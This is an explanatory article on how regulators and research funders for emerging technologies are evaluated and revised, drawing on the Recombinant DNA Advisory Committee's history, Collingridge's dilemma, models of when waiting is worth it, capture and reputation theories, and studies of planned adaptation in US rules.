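# How regulatory and research institutions for emerging technologies are evaluated and revised

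## The institutions, the principles behind them and what can be evaluated

Regulatory and research institutions for emerging technologies are the public and professional bodies that make rules for a new technology, fund the research behind it, or review that research for dangers. Most of the older ones developed in the twentieth century to deal with drugs, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and several governments have added bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Evaluating such a body means finding out whether it does what its founders set it up to do and what effects its work has. Revising it means changing its rules, powers or budget, or closing it. Governments sometimes revise these bodies without evaluating them first.

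### Kinds of body

A regulator is a body with legal power to set or enforce rules on an activity. For example, a company must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying an unapproved drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. A research funder is a public or private body that decides which research to pay for. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, funds much of the basic science at American universities.

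Advisory committees give officials expert opinion that is usually non-binding. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) gives examples ranging from how often to screen people for cancer to how to keep asteroids from hitting the Earth. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

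A testing institute measures what a technology can do and normally has no power to forbid it. The UK AI Security Institute carries out pre-deployment evaluations, testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. It concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals would give part of this work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves or recognises to check AI developers against safety criteria.

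In practice, institutions mix these roles. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, is not a regulator, but since 1976 it has made following safety rules a condition of its funding. An institution that receives NIH funds for any work with recombinant DNA must follow the rules in all its recombinant DNA work, including work funded by others.

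### Principles that pull against each other

One old principle is that scientists should govern science. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research in the 1940s, wanted wartime controls on science lifted when the war ended. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects" and proposed a new funding agency to protect it. The agency would have steady funding and no laboratories of its own, and it would let universities choose their staff, methods and topics. Bush also wanted the agency to be fully responsible to the president and Congress, but he said little about how this might conflict with the universities' freedom.

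In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their work by responding to what others publish. He compared them to people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle, who finish soonest if each watches the others and steps in whenever a newly laid piece makes another move possible. A supervisor who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person. Polanyi also held that standards are maintained across science because each researcher can judge the neighbouring fields, whose members can judge the next ones along. He concluded that a ministry that steered research towards useful ends would disrupt this coordination and get less science of any kind.

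Polanyi's argument is about who can best choose research problems. It does not cover experiments that may hurt people outside the laboratory, because skill at judging whether a result is interesting does not give anyone the right to decide what risks those people should bear. It also does not settle who is accountable for public money. President Truman vetoed the first NSF bill in 1947 because it would have put a federal agency under part-time private citizens who chose its director. Under the 1950 law, the president appoints the director. France Córdova, who later held the post, noted this departure from the original plan in her foreword to the anniversary edition of Bush's report.

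The principles of precaution and freedom to innovate differ on who must produce evidence when there is little of it. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), written by an expert committee under the US National Academies, includes both positions. It quotes Donald Fredrickson, a former NIH director, who considered unknown risk "a compelling reason for caution". The committee itself thought oversight should lapse unless it brings a benefit. The two positions are compatible if rules start out cautious and relax as knowledge accumulates, but someone has to gather that knowledge. Planned adaptation arranges for this in advance by combining a commitment to re-examine a rule with a programme to gather new evidence for the re-examination. Without it, early rules can stay in force long after the reasons for them have gone, because technology tends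 to change faster than the law that governs it (the pacing problem).

A third principle is independence. A body needs distance from industry to avoid capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and distance from politics so that a minister cannot dictate its technical findings. But most people who understand a new technology work in its industry, and a body that no elected official can control is accountable to no one. In practice, independence is often poorly protected. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how the US health secretary dismissed every member of the federal vaccine advisory committee in 2025 and chose their replacements.

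The last principle is that whoever promotes a technology should not also regulate it. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission developed civilian nuclear reactors, encouraged utilities to build them, and licensed the same reactors as safe. By the early 1970s its critics were arguing that promoting nuclear power had corrupted its licensing. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate administration that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

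The division removed a conflict of interest within one organisation. It could not by itself change the people or their habits, because the new regulator took over the old one's regulatory staff. The new regulator also still depended on the industry for much of its information. Supporters of separation tend to overlook that it also gives a regulator reason to refuse too many applications, since a body whose only duty is safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful reactors.

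### Objects, yardsticks and the missing comparison

An evaluator can judge a rule, a decision, a procedure or a whole body, and a verdict on one is not a verdict on the others. In the FDA's control of human trials, the thirty-day limit for objecting to a proposed trial is a rule, an order to suspend a particular trial is a decision, and the way the agency consults outside experts is a procedure. A study could show that the thirty-day limit is too short without showing whether the FDA, as a body, protects patients well.

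The choice of criterion also matters. An evaluator can judge whether a body met its legal duties, such as answering within thirty days. An evaluator can also judge the body's capacity, which is the staff, skill, money, information and legal power it can use, or its output, such as reviews, inspections, licences or grants. Outcomes are the effects of that work in the world, such as fewer injuries or better medicines.

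An institution's output is the easiest thing to count, but it is easy to misread. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA reviewed 840 applications between 1996 and 2013 to test gene transfer products in people, and none of those products had yet reached the market. Either a strict agency that blocked good treatments or a sound agency faced with an immature science could have produced those figures.

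Choosing between such readings requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the institution or rule. The central difficulty of the subject is that nobody can observe it. Ex ante evaluation, which estimates a rule's effects before it is adopted, has to predict what will happen both with and without the rule. Ex post evaluation measures the effects afterwards, but it can draw only on what happened with the rule in place. Simple comparisons mislead because governments create oversight bodies where they already expect danger, the technology matures while the body is at work, and several bodies often review the same case. The best substitutes for the counterfactual are randomised experiments and natural experiments. In a natural experiment, a change outside the researcher's control affects only some cases, and the researcher compares them with the rest.

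Neither helps much with tail risk, an outcome of low probability and very large harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of research has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year with no oversight, and that a good oversight body would halve that chance. The probability of forty disaster-free years is then 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent, with no oversight, and 0.995^40, or about 82 per cent, with the body in place. The clean record is only about 1.2 times as likely with the body as without it, so it is almost no evidence that the body works.

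Whatever the evidence, governments can revise institutions in several ways. The mildest is to amend a rule. They can also change a body's powers or budget, split it, merge it with another, or abolish it. A sunset clause can abolish a body by default, since it ends a law or body on a set date unless somebody renews it. Most US federal advisory committees are subject to one, and their charters lapse after two years unless renewed.

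### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, 1974 to 2019

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, some of its pioneers feared that altered microbes might spread cancer or new infections, and they put off their experiments. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences met once, in April 1974. In a letter published that July, it asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment: work that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and work that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. It also asked the NIH to consider setting up a committee on the hazards.

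The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to match safeguards to the expected risk of each kind of experiment and to postpone some kinds. The RAC turned these conclusions into the NIH guidelines of 1976, which required every institution they covered to run a local biosafety committee. So scientists had asked for the rules and largely written them. The RAC had only expert members at first, but the NIH soon added lay members, beginning with a professor of government. Members of Congress introduced bills to replace the guidelines with law and extend the rules to private research, but none passed.

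The first revisions loosened the rules. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH exempted certain types of experiment and moved decisions to the local level as understanding of the risks improved. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. That record could equally mean that the technique was never very dangerous or that the guidelines made it safe.

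The RAC then began reviewing trials that put genes into patients, and examined the written plan, or protocol, of every trial. By the mid-1990s the protocols were numerous and often alike, and the FDA had hired its own specialists. In 1996 the NIH proposed to abolish the RAC. Public resistance saved the committee, but it lost its power to approve trials and could only advise. According to NIH figures reported by the Institute of Medicine, the share of protocols that went to public review fell from 100 per cent in 1992 to 37 per cent in 2002 and 20 per cent in 2012.

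In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died in a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had reviewed the protocol. Later inquiries found conflicts of interest, unapproved changes to the trial, omissions in the consent documents and poor reporting of harmful events. Many researchers had been reporting such events to the FDA but not to the NIH. Much of what went wrong was in how the trial was conducted, which the RAC could not see from the protocol. The two agencies addressed this gap fairly directly by adopting common reporting forms in 2001 and opening a shared public database of trials in 2004.

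In 2013, the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine to formally evaluate whether gene transfer still justified extra review of individual protocols. The evaluation covered that procedure, not the RAC as a whole. The Institute's committee worked for eight months and started from the position that any burden should be removed if doing so wouldn't endanger participants.

The Institute of Medicine had little evidence on whether the reviews made trials safer. The main study, by Scharschmidt and Lo in 2006, covered 53 public reviews and listed the concerns RAC members had raised, most often the need to exclude patients at higher risk. It did not grade how serious the concerns were. It also did not compare gene transfer with other new treatments at the same stage, so it could not show that gene transfer needed a special committee. As evidence that such a committee was unnecessary, the Institute cited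 the United Kingdom, which had moved most of its own gene therapy committee's duties elsewhere, apparently without harm to patients. This evidence came from comments by people in drug development, who had an interest in lighter review.

The committee nevertheless concluded with confidence that the RAC's past value in ensuring safe trials was "immense" and that individual review no longer offered unique benefits except in special cases. The first conclusion is about outcomes, but the committee had evidence only of outputs. The second is better supported because it rests mainly on capacity, and the FDA demonstrably had expertise in 2013 that it had lacked in 1974.

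The committee recommended public review only where other bodies could not review the protocol adequately and at least one of three conditions held: the trial used a vector (the carrier that takes the gene into the cell), gene or delivery method new to humans; its safety data came from an unproven laboratory model; or it carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known. The NIH director could still send a protocol to review on social or ethical grounds. The committee applied these criteria to three protocols that the RAC had recently chosen for review. A trial of an untried gene and delivery route in children with a fatal nerve disease would still go to public review. A trial that put a replicating virus into the veins of brain-tumour patients might. A late-stage cancer trial with familiar components would not, although RAC members had wanted to discuss its design. This was a small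 evaluation of the rule in advance. It compared decisions about which trials to review, but did not assess whether patients in the third trial would lose anything without public review.

NIH (2016) wrote the recommendations into its guidelines, leaving local review boards and biosafety committees to decide whether to ask for a RAC review. They did so for about 1 per cent of protocols, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026); Gostin had chaired the 2013 committee. Few trials may have needed the RAC, but local committees may also have been reluctant to ask. One member of the public told the NIH that RAC members might have picked more protocols if they had had the chance.

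In August 2018 the NIH proposed to end the reviews. Kahn and Mastroianni's *Sunset on the RAC* reports that the NIH director and the head of the FDA had jointly argued in a medical journal that special oversight was no longer necessary. The proposal drew 43 comments, few of them wholly for or against. Some respondents objected that local committees lacked the expertise and relied on the RAC's public discussions. NIH (2019) replied that saying so "undermines the authority of the IBC", the local biosafety committee. This reply asserted the committees' legal duty but did not address whether they had the expertise. The NIH also held that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of gene transfer. Because so little had been measured, the evidence was equally insufficient to show that the reviews were useless, so the decision depended on where the NIH placed the burden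 of proof.

The April 2019 change went further than the evaluation behind it. The Institute of Medicine had wanted every trial to stay on the NIH register and someone to keep pooling reports of harm across trials. Instead, the NIH stopped accepting protocols and safety reports, and so stopped updating the public database created after Gelsinger's death. The FDA still reviewed every trial, but not in public.

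The RAC itself continued under a new name, as a forum on emerging biotechnologies in general. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing it too, which Finch and Gostin describe as part of a wider efficiency drive. Abrams counts it among the 75 of the health department's 273 advisory committees that ended that year.

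## Theories of when a regulator is adequate

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee imposed strict rules while its members knew little about the technique, and relaxed them as they learned more. Other regulators may learn about a danger too late, or learn in time but lack the power or the will to act. Scholars in several disciplines have tried to predict when regulators will fail in these ways, and some argue that no regulator could control certain technologies.

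### Early ignorance and late weakness

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily redirect or stop a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, businesses, jobs and other technologies depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For example, governments could easily have restricted cars in 1900, when they had no way to foresee smog, but by the time they knew about smog in 1970, their citizens depended on cars to get to work.

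Collingridge's main remedy was to favour decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. He expected correction to be expensive for technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. A system of many small generators is easier to change, though it gives up the savings of large scale. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and he warned that forecasts can hide a mistake. When planners expect demand for energy to grow, they build extra power stations, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast then looks correct.

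Genus and Stirling fault Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over it. Collingridge's remedy also works only for harms that appear slowly enough to notice and that stop when the activity stops, so it is little help against the release of an organism that spreads by itself.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the dilemma real in practice but milder than its starkest version. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators did not need to understand a novel engine to know what its exhaust would do, because the pollutants were already familiar. They did eventually control emissions, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The slowest and most bitter cases were those where the way of doing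 harm was new. In the 1970s, for example, chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, which industry already used widely, could destroy the ozone layer.

Parson also expected trouble with loosely defined technologies, including AI and nanotechnology. Each name covers many different activities, so a rule written for the name can restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Parson based the categories on a broad reading of well-known cases, not a systematic sample, and conceded that late control counts as success only if natural systems can tolerate the delay.

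### Laws that fall behind

Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, attributes the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology, partly to lawmakers writing statutes as if circumstances won't change, and partly to legislatures, agencies and courts having become slower to make changes. In 1990, for example, the US Congress set graduated requirements for states with smoggy air and tied them to one numerical ozone standard, even though the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

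Outdated laws can be too strict as well as too lax. A 1958 American law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. Research later suggested that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

American agencies are slow partly because they must gather enough evidence for a new rule to survive a challenge in court. While they do so, a young industry grows and gains political allies. By the time an agency can justify a rule, it may lack the political power to adopt one. In such cases, the legal need for evidence helps create Collingridge's dilemma.

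*Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. This figure does not show how many of those regulations are inadequate, because a rule that has never been amended may still work. Laws against fraud and negligence, for example, apply to new products without any change of wording. Thierer's answer to the pacing problem is "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and guidance that are easy to revise but hard to enforce. But he accepts that precautionary restrictions may be justified for catastrophic or irreversible harms.

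A regulator that cannot keep up could instead hold the technology back until it has caught up.

### What waiting is worth

An example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a technology yields 10 units of value in each of two periods. It has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, in which case any use causes an irreversible loss of 200 units. The regulator can allow it now, or wait one period, learn whether it is harmful, and allow it only if it is safe.

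Allowing the technology now yields 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the expected value is 0. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the loss, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The regulator should wait because 9 is greater than 0.

Now suppose the harm is a loss of 20 that stops when the regulator withdraws the technology after the first period. If the technology is safe, allowing it now yields 20. If it is harmful, it yields 10 but causes a loss of 20 before withdrawal, for a net loss of 10. The expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17. Waiting is still worth 9, so the regulator should allow the technology now and watch it. This example illustrates Collingridge's remedy, because going ahead is reasonable when the regulator can correct the decision.

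Both calculations assume that the regulator will learn by waiting whether the technology is harmful. Now the loss is again an irreversible 200, but the regulator's tests detect a harmful technology only with probability d, and the regulator allows the technology if they find nothing. The probability that the technology is harmful and the tests miss it is 0.1 × (1 − d), and the net loss is then 190 (the loss of 200 minus the benefit of 10). Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 19(1 − d), which is positive only when d is greater than about 0.53.

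| Type of harm | What waiting reveals | Value of allowing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of 200 | The truth | 0 | 9 |
| Loss of 20 that stops on withdrawal | The truth | 17 | 9 |
| Irreversible loss of 200 | Harm, half the time | 0 | −0.5 |
| Irreversible loss of 200 | Nothing | 0 | −10 |

In the last row, the regulator loses a period of benefits and then runs the same risk as before. Delay is valuable only for what the regulator can learn during it. A regulator whose tests fall below the 0.53 threshold would do better to refuse the technology permanently, which is worth 0, than to wait and then approve it.

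*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the same choice in much more detail. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each of these is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the model, the best policy is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add the others as confidence grows.

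In the model's numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20 per cent probability of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's learning rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

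Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a few years' delay loses only a small share of their total value. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which the example sets at 4 per cent. At that rate, a permanent annual loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth about 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent about 500 times. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

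The model's most important assumption is that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach more, or might increase the danger. If people learn mainly through use, then decades of waiting would resemble the last row of the table. Small trials would be better, provided they could not themselves cause the irreversible loss.

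Acemoglu and Lensman also show why unregulated companies would adopt a new technology too fast. A company counts only the damage that falls on itself. It may even adopt the technology first where the public has most to lose, since pervasive disinformation could harm democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector but could not correct the order in which sectors adopt. Banning the most dangerous uses until a set date could correct it, if the regulator knew which uses those were. AI developers release new systems every few months, so keeping AI adoption close to the path in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would require a regulator with unusually strong powers.

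### Which mistakes a regulator fears

These calculations assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. In practice officials also have careers and budgets to protect, and these affect which mistakes they try hardest to avoid.

A regulator that approves products can err by admitting a harmful one or refusing a useful one. In the example above, admitting a harmful technology causes a loss of 190 and refusing a safe one a loss of only 10, but safe technologies are nine times as common. If tests detect 90 per cent of harmful technologies and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 7.1. If the same tests also wrongly flag half of the safe ones, waiting is worth 2.6.

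Wrong refusals are much harder to see than wrong approvals. A patient injured by an approved drug has a diagnosis and may hire a lawyer, and legislators may hold hearings. People who die because a drug was unavailable usually never learn that it would have saved them, so economists have to estimate these losses from drug approval data. This biases regulators towards refusal, though less so when the people waiting are organised and know what they are waiting for, as AIDS activists were when they pressed the FDA for faster access to experimental drugs in the late 1980s.

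In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. He said companies want four things from government: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that weaken substitute products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive, because new companies enter the industry to share them. Stigler pointed out that the federal board regulating American airlines had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The article became the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note, in a chapter on its influence, that it never uses the phrase.

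Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. If railways had influenced the limits, the limits should have been tighter where rail journeys were short, since lorries competed best over short distances, and looser where farmers owned many lorries and where roads were good. Across 48 states, all three patterns held for four-wheeled lorries, and the three factors together explained half of the variation in limits. For six-wheeled lorries they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant.

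This is limited evidence for capture in the usual sense. The limits hurt haulage, the regulated industry, and benefited a rival. An honest regulator would also have allowed heavier vehicles on stronger roads. Later economists have been more cautious than Stigler. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule may benefit the public and still protect large companies. For example, established companies can afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones.

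Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the main rival account. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) treats drug approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. At each point the regulator weighs what more it could learn against the political pressure to decide. That pressure varies from drug to drug because some groups of patients are better organised than others. Large companies can receive favourable treatment in such a system even if the regulator is not acting on their behalf.

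Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's control of drugs, argues that the agency's power came mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. The FDA earned much of that reputation in the early 1960s by holding up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics FDA*, Carpenter defined a reputation as an audience's beliefs about an organisation, and stressed that an agency has several audiences. Doctors, companies and members of Congress may each see it differently. A regulator that depends on their respect has reason to resist industry, but also to avoid embarrassing decisions and to be slow to admit old mistakes.

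It is hard to tell from approval decisions alone whether a regulator is captured or protecting its reputation, since both can produce slow approvals and an advantage for large companies. A better test is what the regulator does when a large company's approved product turns out to be dangerous. A captured agency would protect the product, while one concerned for its reputation might withdraw it or hide its own error. The reputation account is difficult to refute because it allows for both responses. In *Drug Kingpin*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, former FDA official Henry Miller praised Carpenter's history but found it less useful on what motivates regulators.

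### Accidents that no regulator can prevent

Even a well-informed and well-motivated regulator may fail if the technology itself cannot be made safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Some systems have what Perrow called interactive complexity: small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer foresaw. Some are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads from part to part faster than anyone can intervene. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are.

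Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new interactions. Perrow also thought such systems make contradictory demands on managers, who need strict central control to contain fast-spreading trouble but must leave operators free to improvise when the trouble is unforeseen. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power but could tolerate and improve aviation and chemical plants.

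Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view, now known as high-reliability theory, by studying organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier's flight deck, senior officers direct routine work, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. These organisations switch between central and local control as conditions change, which is an answer to Perrow's point about contradictory demands.

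Perrow's theory implies that a regulator's most important decision is whether to permit the technology at all, whereas the Berkeley theory implies that a regulator can do a great deal by checking how operators train, report errors and share authority.

The safety record of civil nuclear power seems to support the Berkeley group. Parson counts it as a success and credits backup safety systems, a small number of sites, competent operators and broad political support for strict control. Parson's review estimates no radiation deaths from Three Mile Island and about 4,000 early deaths from Chernobyl, compared with about 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power station pollution in 2010 alone. Parson admits that a few decades without a worse accident may be too short a period to judge. The many small failures recorded at plants are better evidence, because they show whether the safeguards work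 when something goes wrong.

Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow gave no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe period doesn't refute his theory. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck, and an organisation that has an accident can be reclassified as not highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to avoid these problems by studying near misses. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental war and so seemed highly reliable. Sagan found a series of false warnings and dangerous errors in the records, some from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better.

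### The 2026 account of emerging technologies

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 paper for George Washington University, the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener identify four features that often make emerging technologies difficult to regulate. Regulators begin with little information, the technology keeps changing, it may produce extreme harms or benefits, and people may react to the rules in ways that defeat them.

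Rowell and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default when information is scarce and change is rapid. This is a form of planned adaptation, with regular reviews and step-by-step updates. It resembles Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to correct, but extends it to the rules. Political obstacles can still prevent correction, because by the time of a scheduled review the industry may have become too powerful for anyone to tighten the rules.

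Adaptive regulation is much less useful against extreme harms, since a regulator cannot learn from a catastrophe in time to prevent it. Rowell and Wiener therefore recommend that regulators first specify the extreme outcomes that concern them and then use scenario planning to imagine how these might happen. Scenarios can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, and so improve the chance of detecting it. But they don't show how likely the danger is, which the choice between waiting and going ahead depends on.

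The paper also considers how people react to rules, which the waiting model leaves out. Companies may get around a rule, or the public may turn against it. Parson mentions that researchers easily avoided clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research by making small changes in method that took them outside the legal definitions. Rules can also make a regulator less well informed, because a company has a reason not to run a test if reporting a dangerous result leads to a ban.

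In response, Rowell and Wiener propose preparing for harm as well as trying to prevent it. Marchant and Stevens (2017) had earlier proposed similar measures, which they called resilience, for technologies whose risks nobody can predict. Such measures can also cause harm. After the Fukushima reactor failures of 2011, evacuation helped keep the public's radiation exposure very low, but according to Parson, about fifty ill and elderly people died because of the disruption.

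### What theory can settle

Models can show that an argument is incomplete. For example, someone who calls for a pause of several years needs to explain what people would learn or build during it. Models can also show which facts a choice depends on, but they cannot supply those facts, and economists who start with different assumptions recommend different policies.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two competing technologies and makes a case for liability, under which companies pay for harm after it happens. The best policy in the model depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. Liability is attractive because a regulator need not predict the harm. It works less well when the harm is greater than the company can pay. In the irreversible example above, a company with assets of 50 would expect to pay only 0.1 × 50 = 5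 in damages. If it received the whole benefit of 20, it would expect a profit of 15 and go ahead, although the technology's expected value to society is 0.

In the same example, the decision to wait depends on a precise estimate of the share of harmful technologies that the regulator's tests catch. If they catch 60 per cent, waiting is worth 1.4. If they catch 50 per cent, it is worth −0.5, and permanent refusal is better. Theory cannot determine which figure is right for a particular regulator. Estimating the share requires a record of the dangers that the regulator found and those that it missed, and the missed ones may not be discovered for years.

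## Studies of whether laws provide for their own revision

Rowell and Wiener's advice to schedule regular reviews of a rule helps only if governments carry out the reviews and act on them. The easiest way to check is to look for review clauses in laws, then search agency records for evidence that the reviews took place and changed something. Researchers have done this for American safety and environmental rules and, more recently, for European laws on digital technology.

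### Reviews that American agencies promised

American governments have often promised to re-examine old rules. A 1946 statute lets affected groups ask an agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain any refusal to consider the request. President Carter ordered periodic reviews in 1978, and President Reagan ordered more in 1981. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to find rules it could drop.

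McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out what resulted from such programmes. Among the government-wide ones, only the 1992 exercise had a public account of its results. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on both Reagan's and Bush's reforms, had difficulty identifying specific changes even from that exercise.

McCray and colleagues applied two tests to 32 federal initiatives that had been reported as programmes for revising rules. They found eleven in a 1996 report to the American Bar Association on the 1992 exercise, and twelve more by asking lawyers and officials. The other nine were government-wide measures.

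To pass the first test, authenticity, an initiative had to have been carried out by the agency and had to involve changes to the substance of rules. More than half of the 32 initiatives failed. Six were published promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. They also found no sign that the Federal Aviation Administration had gone ahead with a plan to regularly ask the public to name the agency's three worst rules.

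The second test, relevance, was whether the programme had both parts of planned adaptation: a commitment to re-examine and new evidence. Some agencies were "changing without learning", meaning that they altered or dropped rules without trying to find out what the rules had done. Others were "learning without changing". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past safety rules, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

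Five programmes passed both tests.

| Programme | What prompts a review | Source of new evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A five-year deadline in law | Published science and research planned for the review | Missed deadlines |
| Aircraft safety | An accident or near miss | Independent investigators | Learns mainly from failures |
| Safety of approved drugs | Signs of harm in patients | Reports, largely from doctors | Doctors have little incentive to report |
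| Human nutrition standards | Sponsors' willingness to pay | Expert panels | Lost its core funding in 1995 |
| Animal nutrition standards | Sponsors' willingness to pay | Expert panels | Declining funding |

Only the air quality programme combines a legal deadline with research aimed at the next review. McCray and colleagues call the drug programme a weak form of planned adaptation. They also describe a stronger version, proposed by the Institute of Medicine in 2006, in which each new drug would receive a full review after five years on the market.

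The share of all American federal rules that adapt is probably much lower than five in 32, because the 32 were programmes that people already thought of as reviews. The search was informal, and McCray and colleagues accept that it may have missed some cases.

They noticed two patterns among the five programmes. In each, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide whether to change the rule. In the three most prominent programmes, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. Congress, for example, designed the air quality reviews and made the accident investigators independent in 1975. Agencies were reluctant to adapt for several reasons. Officials said their budgets barely covered new rules, and an agency that keeps changing its rules can look weak or open to political pressure.

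### The five-yearly air quality reviews

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, including nitrogen oxides and particulate matter (tiny particles). In 1977 Congress ordered it to review each limit every five years, beginning in 1980. Legislators added the requirement at the last minute, while reconciling the House and Senate versions of the bill.

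A review starts in the EPA's research office, where staff write a long summary of what scientists know about the pollutant's effects on health. Outside specialists on the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee check the summary. The EPA's policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency decides. This order makes it harder for officials to adjust their reading of the science to suit the limit they prefer.

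The reviews of particulate matter changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. At first the agency was mainly concerned with visible black smoke and limited the total quantity of suspended particles. Studies then showed that smaller particles were most strongly associated with illness, so the EPA switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across and later set a limit for those under 2.5.

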